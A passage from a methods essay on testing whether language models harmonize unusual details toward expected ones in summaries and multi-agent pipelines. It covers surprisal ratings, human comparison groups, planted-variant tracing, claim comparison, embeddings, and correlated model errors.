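The scores depended heavily on rare words. The correlation between a verse's perplexity and the rarity of its rarest word was 0.67 in the *Iliad* and 0.70 in the *Odyssey*, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One of the five most unexpected verses in the *Iliad* mentions black beans and chickpeas. A copyist would have had no particular reason to change these words, so high perplexity alone doesn't make this a harder reading in an editor's sense. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest dividing perplexity by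 the measure of rarity. They also propose testing whether students find high-perplexity verses harder to translate, but haven't yet shown that students do.

Comparing two versions of the same sentence avoids some of this problem. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (Levchenko, 2026) paired 732 sentences from seventeenth-century books with modern versions. On average, the old version had 2.42 times the perplexity of the modern one. The ratio was 3.22 for an academic preface from 1687 but 1.81 for a set of descriptive portraits from 1689, so genre mattered more than age.

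Levchenko's results suggest several precautions for rating matched items:

- **Give the rating model the document's date and type.** Stating that a text was seventeenth-century Italian reduced its perplexity by an average of 58 percent.
- **Avoid short fragments.** One 31-character fragment scored 2,697.5, while a 239-character sentence from a religious treatise scored 17.1.
- **Don't mix styles.** Replacing the old long *s* in the 1687 text but keeping its old vocabulary made it more surprising, perhaps because the result was neither consistently old nor consistently modern.
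- **Write both versions the same way.** GPT-5-mini produced Levchenko's modern sentences. They may therefore have been especially predictable to another language model.

### Larger models and human readers

People generally spend longer on words with higher surprisal. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages. But better language models don't necessarily predict reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families and found that the smallest model in each family matched reading times best. The larger models predicted names, nouns and adjectives more strongly than people seemed to. One explanation in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) is that larger models learn more complex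 associations for rare words than people do.

This is a serious problem for matched items because the planted details are often names and nouns. A large model might rate an obscure surname as easy when most readers would find it odd.

The remedy is to use smaller or simpler models for the ratings. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that reading time was more closely related to the frequencies of single words and adjacent word pairs than to those of longer sequences. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) used a model with 70 million parameters for its main analysis, then checked the results with others of up to 13 billion. An experimenter could do the same and discard items on which the ratings disagree.

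Simple word counts would miss some kinds of difficulty, though, such as the oddness of a ferry in a document where every other group took a bus, so human ratings should decide those cases. Reading time is also an imperfect standard. Michaelov and Levy note that readers' first look at a word usually lasts less than 250 milliseconds, which may be too short to decide that a detail looks wrong.

### Cotterell's objection

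Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, makes a more basic criticism of surprisal theory, which holds that the effort of reading a word rises in proportion to its surprisal under some language model, apart from a baseline that depends on the context. Cotterell argues that this claim can't be proved wrong unless researchers specify the model, because they can always construct one that fits.

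If d(w) is the difficulty of word w in some context, the constructed model gives w the probability

q(w) = e^(−d(w)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−d) over all possible words, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

−ln q(w) = d(w) + ln Z.

The surprisal of every word in that context therefore equals its difficulty plus the same constant. Suppose "Wednesdays" has a difficulty of 3, "Sundays" has a difficulty of 1, and no other word is possible. The constructed model gives them probabilities of 12 and 88 percent, and their surprisals differ by exactly 2. If people had found "Sundays" harder by the same amount, the same method would have reversed the probabilities.

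Cotterell compares the problem to defining force as whatever makes the equation F = ma true. The equation makes testable predictions only when a separate law, such as the law of gravity, determines the force. He argues that researchers long had an independent way to choose a language model, because they assumed the best model of ordinary text would also be the best model of readers. He thinks the evidence about larger models has undermined this assumption. He prefers to base the model on independent facts about people, such as the limits of their memory.

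The matched-pair test uses surprisal to choose items, so it doesn't depend on surprisal theory being a correct account of reading. But if an experimenter saw that a model had changed "Wednesdays" to "Sundays" and called "Sundays" easier for that reason, every change would count as a harmonization. The experimenter should therefore choose the rating models, collect the human ratings and label both versions before running the test, so that the score can come out at zero or below.

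### Why a model shouldn't rate its own items

If the same model rates the items and writes the summaries, a positive score would be much less informative. The test would be partly circular, because the model's mistakes will tend to replace words it finds surprising with words it expects. It wouldn't be fully circular, because the ratings measure what the model expects when it hasn't seen the planted detail, while the summary also depends on the source.

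The remedy is to have people and models from other families rate the items. The human ratings are the more important check, because the other models may share much of the tested model's training text. The tested model's own surprisal can still be useful afterwards. If changes are more common where its surprisal for the hard version is highest, learned expectation is a more likely explanation.

### Controls for other explanations

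Real documents contain mistakes, so changing an odd detail can be reasonable. According to the account in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025), readers weigh how likely a message is against how likely an error is to have produced it. Suppose ten times as many libraries close on Sundays as on Wednesdays, and a writer types the wrong one of these two days once in 1,000 times. The odds that "Wednesdays" is correct are then

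(1 × 0.999) / (10 × 0.001),

or about 100 to 1. A reader should keep the unusual day unless mistakes are far more common than this.

The experimenter can add two kinds of document to separate sensible correction from harmonization. In one, another sentence confirms the hard detail, for example by explaining that staff sort returned books on Wednesdays while the library is closed. In the other, the rest of the document shows that the detail is a mistake. A careful summarizer would keep the confirmed detail and flag the mistake. If a model changes confirmed details as often as unconfirmed ones, it isn't making good use of the evidence about errors.

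The test should also compare instructions. One group of trials should ask for an ordinary summary, and another should also tell the model to preserve every detail, even if it looks wrong. If the model were told to correct mistakes, it would make some changes because of that instruction. A test of a particular product should also use that product's real instructions.

The two versions should have the same number of words and, as far as possible, the same number of tokens, so that a preference for brevity doesn't affect the score. The summaries also need the same length limit, because a tighter limit will cause more omissions. Running the test at several limits would show whether changes become more common as the limit gets shorter.

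Memorized text can distort both the difficulty ratings and the summaries. Pavlopoulos and colleagues' model gave the first line of the *Odyssey* a perplexity of about 84,939 when trained without Book 1 and 306 when trained with it. New documents about invented people and places are therefore safer than famous ones. If the training data is public, the experimenter can also search it for long matches. Oh, Zhu and Schuler did this for their reading passages in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), and trained new models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage. The smaller models still matched human reading times better, so memorization of the passages hadn't caused that pattern.

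A language model that grades the summaries may have the same bias as the model under test. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and another answer to grade against it. In some trials, the reference was false, but the grader was still supposed to follow it. On one set of science questions, this lowered GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, but GPT-5's only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent, so newer models may have much less of this problem. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve it.

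Matched items mostly don't need such a judge, because a program can search each summary for "Wednesday" and "Sunday". People who don't know which version the source contained can classify the unclear cases. If a model has to help, it should see only the summary and answer a narrow question, such as which day the library closes, so that any disagreement with the source can't affect its answer.

### A human comparison group

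People also misread unusual statements. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025) cites several studies in which readers often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. Giving the same test to people would show how much of a model's score is typical of anyone who summarizes a document.

Participants should receive the same documents, instructions and length limits as the models. Each person should see only one version of an item, because someone who had read both would notice the planted detail. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* (2023) used four versions of its reading material for this reason. The simplest arrangement for matched items is to give half of the participants the hard version of the library document and the other half the easy one, then switch the groups for the next item.

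Participants should be able to look back at the source while they write, as a model can. If they had to work from memory, the test would resemble Bartlett's experiments more than a copyist's work. If people scored 0.14 and a model scored 0.15, the model would still tend to harmonize, but that would be no reason to think it worse than a human summarizer.

### Results that would count against harmonization

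Before running the test, the experimenter should decide what score is too small to matter. A reasonable limit for many purposes might be 0.05 in either direction, although a medical summarizer would need a stricter one. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026), a preregistered comparison of two models, used a similar check. The main difference wasn't statistically significant, and its whole interval was within 10 percentage points of zero.

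An interval that includes zero is good evidence against a tendency large enough to matter only if it is also narrow. If a model made 6 hard-to-easy changes and 3 easy-to-hard changes in 100 trials each, its score would be 0.03, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.09. That result would be compatible with no tendency or with one large enough to matter. With 30 and 28 changes in 1,000 trials each, the interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.02. This would be good evidence against a tendency large enough to matter for those items and instructions, even though the model had made 58 mistakes. A score clearly below zero would be evidence of a tendency toward the harder reading.

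Some positive scores would also count against a particular explanation. If the model changed the officer's date just as often when the assessor's report was missing, that report couldn't be the cause. If it changed hard details only when the document gave good reason to suspect a mistake, error correction would explain the score better than a general preference for the easier reading.

A model might also almost never change hard details but omit them much more often than easy ones. Its score would be close to zero, indicating no harmonization in the strict sense. Readers would still learn less about what was unusual in the source, so the omission rates for both versions need to appear beside the score.

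## Tracing changes through a pipeline with planted variants

When several agents handle a text in turn, any of them can lose or change a detail, and the final version rarely shows which one did. A researcher could find out by planting recognizable details in the sources, saving every intermediate text and comparing them all. As with the matched-pair test, this design is a proposal and the results in its worked example are invented.

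### Choosing what to plant

A planted variant should be distinctive enough that an agent is unlikely to write it without having read it. "Beeswax" is a good choice for the contents of a warehouse, but "smoke" is useless in an account of a fire. The variant should also be plausible, as in the matched-pair test, and harmless if the text circulates outside the test, which rules out false drug doses and claims about real people.

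A summarizer is right to drop trivial details, so people should rate each detail's importance beforehand, and the researcher should report the results for important details separately. Half of the document sets should have an ordinary detail, such as "paint", where the others have "beeswax". If agents drop both equally often, the oddness of "beeswax" isn't the cause. The researcher can also use the two versions to calculate each agent's matched-pair score, counting only the runs in which that agent received the detail.

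### Three sources and four agents

Suppose a pipeline has three sources about the warehouse fire: the fire officer's report, the insurance assessor's report and a night guard's statement. Each contains 20 planted details. One agent summarizes the two reports, and another summarizes the guard's statement. A third agent merges the summaries, and a fourth writes the final report from the merged text. The collation below shows seven of the 60 details.

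| Source and planted detail | Summary | Merged text | Final report | Changed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer: fire began in bay 7 | bay 7 | bay 7 | bay 7 | nobody |
| Officer: 14 March | 14 March | 14 March | absent | report writer |
| Assessor: 12 March | 12 March | 12 March | 12 March | nobody |
| Assessor: 340 drums of beeswax | drums of paint | drums of paint | drums of paint | summarizer |
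| Officer: alarm rang at 9:40 | rang at 9:40 | rang at 9:40, then failed | rang at 9:40, then failed | merging agent |
| Guard: alarm never rang | never rang | rang at 9:40, then failed | rang at 9:40, then failed | merging agent |
| Guard: green kite on the gate | absent | absent | absent | summarizer |

The final report omits a date, gives the wrong cargo and includes an invented alarm failure, and each problem arose at a different step. The report writer received both dates and used only one. The merging agent conflated two incompatible statements about the alarm. Changing "beeswax" to "paint" may be harmonization to general expectation. The document sets with "paint" in the source would help to test this.

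The next table counts all 60 details. Each row includes only the details that reached that step intact.

| Step | Received | Kept | Altered | Conflated | Lost | Survival rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 60 | 45 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 75 |
| Merging | 45 | 36 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| Final report | 36 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 75 |

The share that survives the whole pipeline is the product of the three rates:

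0.75 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.45, or 27 of 60.

These counts are too small to rank the agents. Even if the details were independent, the 95 percent interval for the last step would run from about 61 to 89 percent. But details in the same document aren't independent, because an agent that writes an unusually short summary will drop many of them at once. The researcher therefore needs many document sets and should calculate the uncertainty from the differences between sets.

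When a detail disappears at one step, an earlier step may have contributed to the loss. The report writer might have dropped the officer's date because the merging agent had put it in a subordinate clause. To check, the researcher can edit the saved merged text to give both dates equal prominence and rerun the last step.

### An experiment with altered financial figures

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) ran a similar test on questions about company accounts. One agent extracted figures from official filings, another calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a narrative, and a fourth reviewed the narrative without access to the filings. After the first agent finished, a program altered 346 of the extracted figures, shifting dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent.

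In a pipeline without checks, the researchers found 96.8 percent of the altered figures in the first agent's text, 92.2 percent after the calculations, 65.9 percent after the narrative and 60.7 percent in the final report. The first percentage is below 100 only because the search missed some numbers written in different units. Most of the loss happened when the third agent turned the calculations into prose.

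A wrong figure can affect the report without appearing in it. In one of Singh and Pawar's examples, the program raises a company's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion, and the next agent calculates a yearly increase of 8.3 percent from the false amount. If the narrative mentions only the increase, a search for "71.2" will find nothing. A researcher should therefore list in advance what an agent could derive from each planted number. If a drum holds 200 kilograms, for example, the researcher should search for "68 tonnes" as well as "340 drums".

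Checking the figures after every agent cut the share of wrong figures that survived to 16.2 percent, compared with 58.4 percent when the check came only at the end. The comparison favours early checks by design, because the pipeline had no way to correct an error found at the end. In about a third of the cases that early checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent didn't supply the correct one.

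### Comparing claims instead of words

Scholars collate manuscripts by comparing words, but a summarizer may change every word of a sentence and preserve its meaning, so the researcher has to compare claims. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, do this with a program that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and they run it in both directions. The examples below apply their labels to "The warehouse held 340 drums of beeswax."

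| Later text | Implies the original? | Implied by the original? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There were 340 drums of beeswax in the warehouse." | yes | yes | equivalent |
| "The warehouse held 340 drums of imported beeswax." | yes | no | expanded |
| "The warehouse held beeswax." | no | yes | contracted |
| "The warehouse had a tin roof." | no | no | lost |
| "The warehouse held no beeswax." | contradicts it | – | contradicted |

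"The warehouse held 340 drums of paint" is harder to label, because a warehouse could hold both. Someone who knows what the researcher planted would recognize the change at once, so a person should check the planted details even if a program labels everything else.

Cao and Dou passed claims through five steps, at each of which a small open model wrote a summary for the next. When the same model did all five steps, the share of claims equivalent to the original fell from 74.7 percent after the first step to 62.7 percent after the fifth. When five different models each did one step, it fell from 93.5 to 31.3 percent. The steepest drop, from 79.3 to 41.6 percent, came at the fourth model, Mistral.

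Mistral may copy poorly, or the wording it received may already have been hard to preserve. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the models always worked in the same order, so a planted-variant test should vary the order. The prompt also specified a "verified" summary but included no evidence, which may have encouraged the models to add their own judgements.

The choice of score matters too. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, split the background of a dispute into short facts, divided them among agents and recorded which ones appeared in the agents' replies over three rounds of discussion. Their score is

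facts in both lists / facts in either list.

If an agent keeps all four of its facts and picks up four more from other agents, its score is 4/8, or 0.5, although it has lost nothing. For tracing losses, the share of its original facts that an agent kept is easier to interpret. The formula works better for the group as a whole, because the full list already includes every agent's facts. In discussions of moral dilemmas where every GPT-4.1 agent read all the others' replies, the group's score for important facts fell to 0.47 after three rounds.

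### Reconstructing a source from several rewrites

Many programs compare two texts by converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then measure the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This method doesn't require matching individual claims.

An editor can reconstruct a lost exemplar from several direct copies. Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo (2025) tried a similar reconstruction with embeddings in *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models*. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 invented news items. In one test, a program deleted a random sentence from each copy. In two others, six models paraphrased the items or rewrote them with a positive or negative slant. The researchers then compared the mean and the median of the copies' embeddings with the embedding of the original.

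| Compared with the original | Deleted sentence | Paraphrase | Slanted rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all copies | 0.9977 | 0.9601 | 0.9763 |
| Median of all copies | 0.9988 | 0.9609 | 0.9801 |
| Llama 3 | – | 0.9540 | 0.9447 |
| Phi-4-mini | – | 0.8946 | 0.9807 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 0.8454 | 0.8699 |

Combining the copies usually gave a better estimate than relying on one model. For slanted rewrites, Phi-4-mini alone did about as well as the median, a result Aguilar-Canto and colleagues compare to Bédier's practice of printing one good manuscript. But they could identify the best model only because they had the originals. The best model also depended on the task. Llama 3 came closest when paraphrasing but was third when adding a slant.

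A more basic limitation is that the median is a list of numbers, not a text, so a reader can't use it to find out whether the source gave 12 or 14 March. Taking the majority reading for each claim would show this, provided the models hadn't all made the same mistake.

High similarity between two texts doesn't show that their facts are the same. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, compared each of 8,327 passages with a near-copy that changed one fact, such as a magnesium surface to a beryllium one, and with a faithful rewrite in a different style. A small embedding model rated the near-copy as closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58 percent of cases. The rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, which made the comparison especially difficult, but summaries also differ greatly in length from their sources.

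Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a program meant to detect when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. The program missed all 56 such changes. It raised an alarm only when similarity fell below 0.60, but two instructions that were identical except that one said "Withhold the study drug" and the other "Administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.96.

Embeddings contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original, the two strongest embedding models placed the paraphrase closer to the original 79 to 90 percent of the time. The test sets had only ten pairs of each type. A researcher could use embeddings to find the sentence most likely to contain a planted detail, but should read that sentence to see whether the detail has changed.

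### Hiding the logs

The logs record which agent read which text. To test whether an analyst can work this out from the texts alone, the researcher can remove the labels and hand over all seven texts, telling the analyst only which three are the sources. The table gives counts of the planted details in the other four.

| Unlabelled text | Officer's details | Assessor's details | Guard's details |
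|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| X | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Y | 8 | 10 | 9 |

P seems to come from the officer's and assessor's reports, and Q from the guard's statement. Every detail in X is also in P or Q, and every detail in Y is also in X. The simplest explanation is that one agent merged P and Q to make X, and another wrote Y from X. X can't come from Y alone, because it has nine distinctive details that Y lacks. Knowing the sources makes the direction of copying much easier to find than for manuscripts.

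X might still come directly from the three sources. It omits the same 15 details as P and Q, but that is only moderate evidence against this, because two summarizers could easily drop the same minor details. The word "paint" is better evidence if an agent that read the assessor's report would rarely make that change.

A program that looks for a family tree would have trouble with this pipeline because it deliberately merges sources, which is a form of contamination. The officer's report, P, X and Y share one set of details, and the assessor's report, P, X and Y share another. These two families of texts cross under the rule Jurczak uses, so the program would reject at least one of them, although both reflect real copying. Tree-building methods are better suited to pipelines in which several agents each rewrite a single text.

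For a pipeline that merges texts, the analyst can propose individual links, such as "X came from P". If the analyst finds all six links in the true history but also proposes that X came directly from the officer's report, precision is 6/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 92 percent. Unlike the score used for Heinrichi, this one can count a reversed link as wrong. The researcher should repeat the exercise with pipelines of different shapes, so that an analyst can't do well by guessing a common shape.

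### When to use the logs

Someone who has saved each agent's input in a pipeline should read the logs instead of inferring the links. Inference is more useful when the texts come from different organizations, when some logs are missing, or when an agent may have found another agent's draft through a search. If five websites publish similar accounts of an event, shared mistakes might show that four of them depend on the fifth. Testing inferences on pipelines with complete logs shows how far to trust them where no logs exist.

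Planted variants are still useful when complete logs exist, because a log shows what an agent received but not what caused its output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues tested automated methods on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. A planted variant makes the task easier because the researcher knows what to look for.

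### When models make the same change independently

If two texts both have "paint" in place of "beeswax", one may have copied the other, or two models may have made the same change. Models often make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined software components that models invented while writing Rust code. It found that 55 percent of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of the other inventions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions make such agreement more likely because they offer only a few wrong answers.

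Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10 and 5 percent and the errors are independent, both models will be wrong 0.5 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure rises to about 2.9 percent.

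Using models from different developers helps only a little. In one of their comparisons, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In the example above, a correlation of 0.26 would still give a shared error rate of 2.2 percent, more than four times the rate for independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so switching to a better model might not solve the problem either.

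For generated text, the researcher also needs to know how often two models make the same change, since one might write "paint" and another "oil". Runs without the source can measure this directly:

- **For a planted detail:** remove it from everything the agent reads, then count how often the agent writes it anyway.
- **For a change made by an earlier agent:** give the later agent the correct original instead of the earlier agent's text, then count how often it makes the same change.

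These runs should use the same model and instructions as the pipeline. If the planted detail never appears in 300 independent runs, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 1 percent.

The result shows how much weight to give a shared reading:

weight = P(reading if the agent copied the other text) / P(reading if it didn't).

Suppose the merging agent keeps the word "paint" in 80 percent of runs when it receives the faulty summary. If it writes "paint" in only 1 percent of runs with the assessor's original report, finding the word in its output multiplies the odds that it copied from the summary by 80. If it writes "paint" in 40 percent of runs with the original report, those odds only double.

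Researchers who combine databases use the same reasoning. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) argues that shared false values are better evidence of copying than shared true ones. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two unreliable databases give the same wrong state capital. Assuming 50 equally likely wrong answers, the calculation gives the shared mistake a weight of about 49. Language models don't choose wrong answers evenly, so it is safer to use measured rates than to assume equal ones.

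### Memory as a second exemplar

A model can also restore a missing detail from its training data. If a summary of a famous fire omits the date, the next agent may add the correct one without having read the original report. The final text would then appear to be based on a source that the log doesn't list. This is contamination from an unseen exemplar, much like when a copyist adds words remembered from another Gospel.

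Invented events avoid most of this problem. To study memory itself, a researcher could change the date in a report about a real event and count how often summaries restore the real one. As a control, the researcher would ask the model for the date without giving it a document. If the model gives the real date in 40 percent of those runs, two summaries that both restore it may have done so independently. A high rate would also make memory a likely source of the change, though an agent with web access could have looked the date up.

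### What Stemma tests

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, apply the manuscript analogy to models instead of texts. Their method, also called Stemma, tests whether one model derives from another, for example through further training. It chooses 40 multiple-choice questions that meet these conditions:

- **Stability:** the original model gives the same answer when the options appear in a different order.
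- **Robustness:** it strongly prefers that answer to the alternatives.
- **Specificity:** the answer is wrong, and an unrelated model rarely gives it.

If a suspect model repeats many of these unusual mistakes, the two models are probably related. Among 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs while wrongly linking 1 percent of the unrelated ones. With random questions, it identified only 14.3 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Excluding questions that the original model answered correctly raised this to 43.9 percent. Much of the remaining improvement came from the unusual mistakes, which serve the same purpose as indicative errors in a stemma of manuscripts.

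Stemma controls for specificity by comparing the suspect with an unrelated model. A test of texts needs a different control, because two texts in a pipeline may come from the same model and have the same mistakes without either being a copy of the other. The control should be the same model without access to the suspected exemplar. Conversely, an unrelated model can copy a text exactly. A positive result from Stemma would be a reason to expect more coincidences between two models' outputs, but it would not be evidence that one output descends from the other.

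### Notes like an editor's apparatus

Scholarly editions often have notes at the foot of the page, called an apparatus, that list other readings and the manuscripts that contain them. A summarizer could similarly write a readable main text and add a note wherever the sources disagree or an important claim has only one source.

| Claim in the main text | Source | Rival reading | No information | Reason for the choice |
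|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fire began on 14 March | officer | 12 March (assessor) | guard | the officer attended the fire |
| It is unclear whether the alarm rang | – | rang at 9:40 (officer); never rang (guard) | assessor | unresolved |
| The warehouse held beeswax | assessor | none | officer, guard | only source |

Many editions save space by listing only the manuscripts that disagree with the main text. This would work poorly for summaries, because readers might assume every other source agrees, when some don't mention the subject. If one source was copied from another, a summary's notes should list the two as one witness. Guan's method of tying claims to quotations could supply the evidence for these notes, but the notes also have to include readings the summarizer rejected.

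Readers may not use the notes. Reingold et al. (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave people AI advice based partly on images and partly on written attributes. Showing them that the two assessments disagreed didn't change their decisions. The interface gave them little help interpreting the disagreement, so notes might be more useful if they included a reason for each choice.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested answers that state what a document says, what the model remembers and whether the two conflict. About half of one model's wrong answers and 38 percent of another's included a warning of a conflict. The researchers didn't test whether people would read or act on these warnings.

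To test an apparatus, a researcher could give one group of readers a plain summary, another the same summary with a general warning that sources may disagree, and a third the summary with notes. The main text should have the wrong reading in half of the cases. Readers would then answer questions such as these:

- What date did the fire officer give?
- Do the sources agree about the alarm?
- Which date would you use in an insurance claim?

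The notes help if readers correct more wrong readings without rejecting more right ones. If they reject more of both, the notes have only made them more suspicious. The researcher should also record how long people take and include cases where all the sources agree.

The planted-variant test can show whether an apparatus also helps other agents. The researcher would run the same pipeline with notes, without notes, and with ordinary text of the same length as the notes, since a longer handoff might preserve more details anyway. Cao and Dou's results suggest that notes could help. When each claim was passed on with a record of its source, evidence and history, 97 percent were still equivalent to the original after five steps with the same model, compared with 62.7 percent without the record. The agents also had to return the claim in a fixed format, which may have encouraged copying, so the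 record may not account for the whole improvement.

The agents reproduced the complete record correctly in only 84 to 94 percent of outputs, depending on the step. If these failures were independent and nothing restored the missing information, about 60 percent of records would be intact after all five steps. The program that runs the pipeline should therefore store the notes and attach them to each handoff, instead of relying on every agent to copy them.
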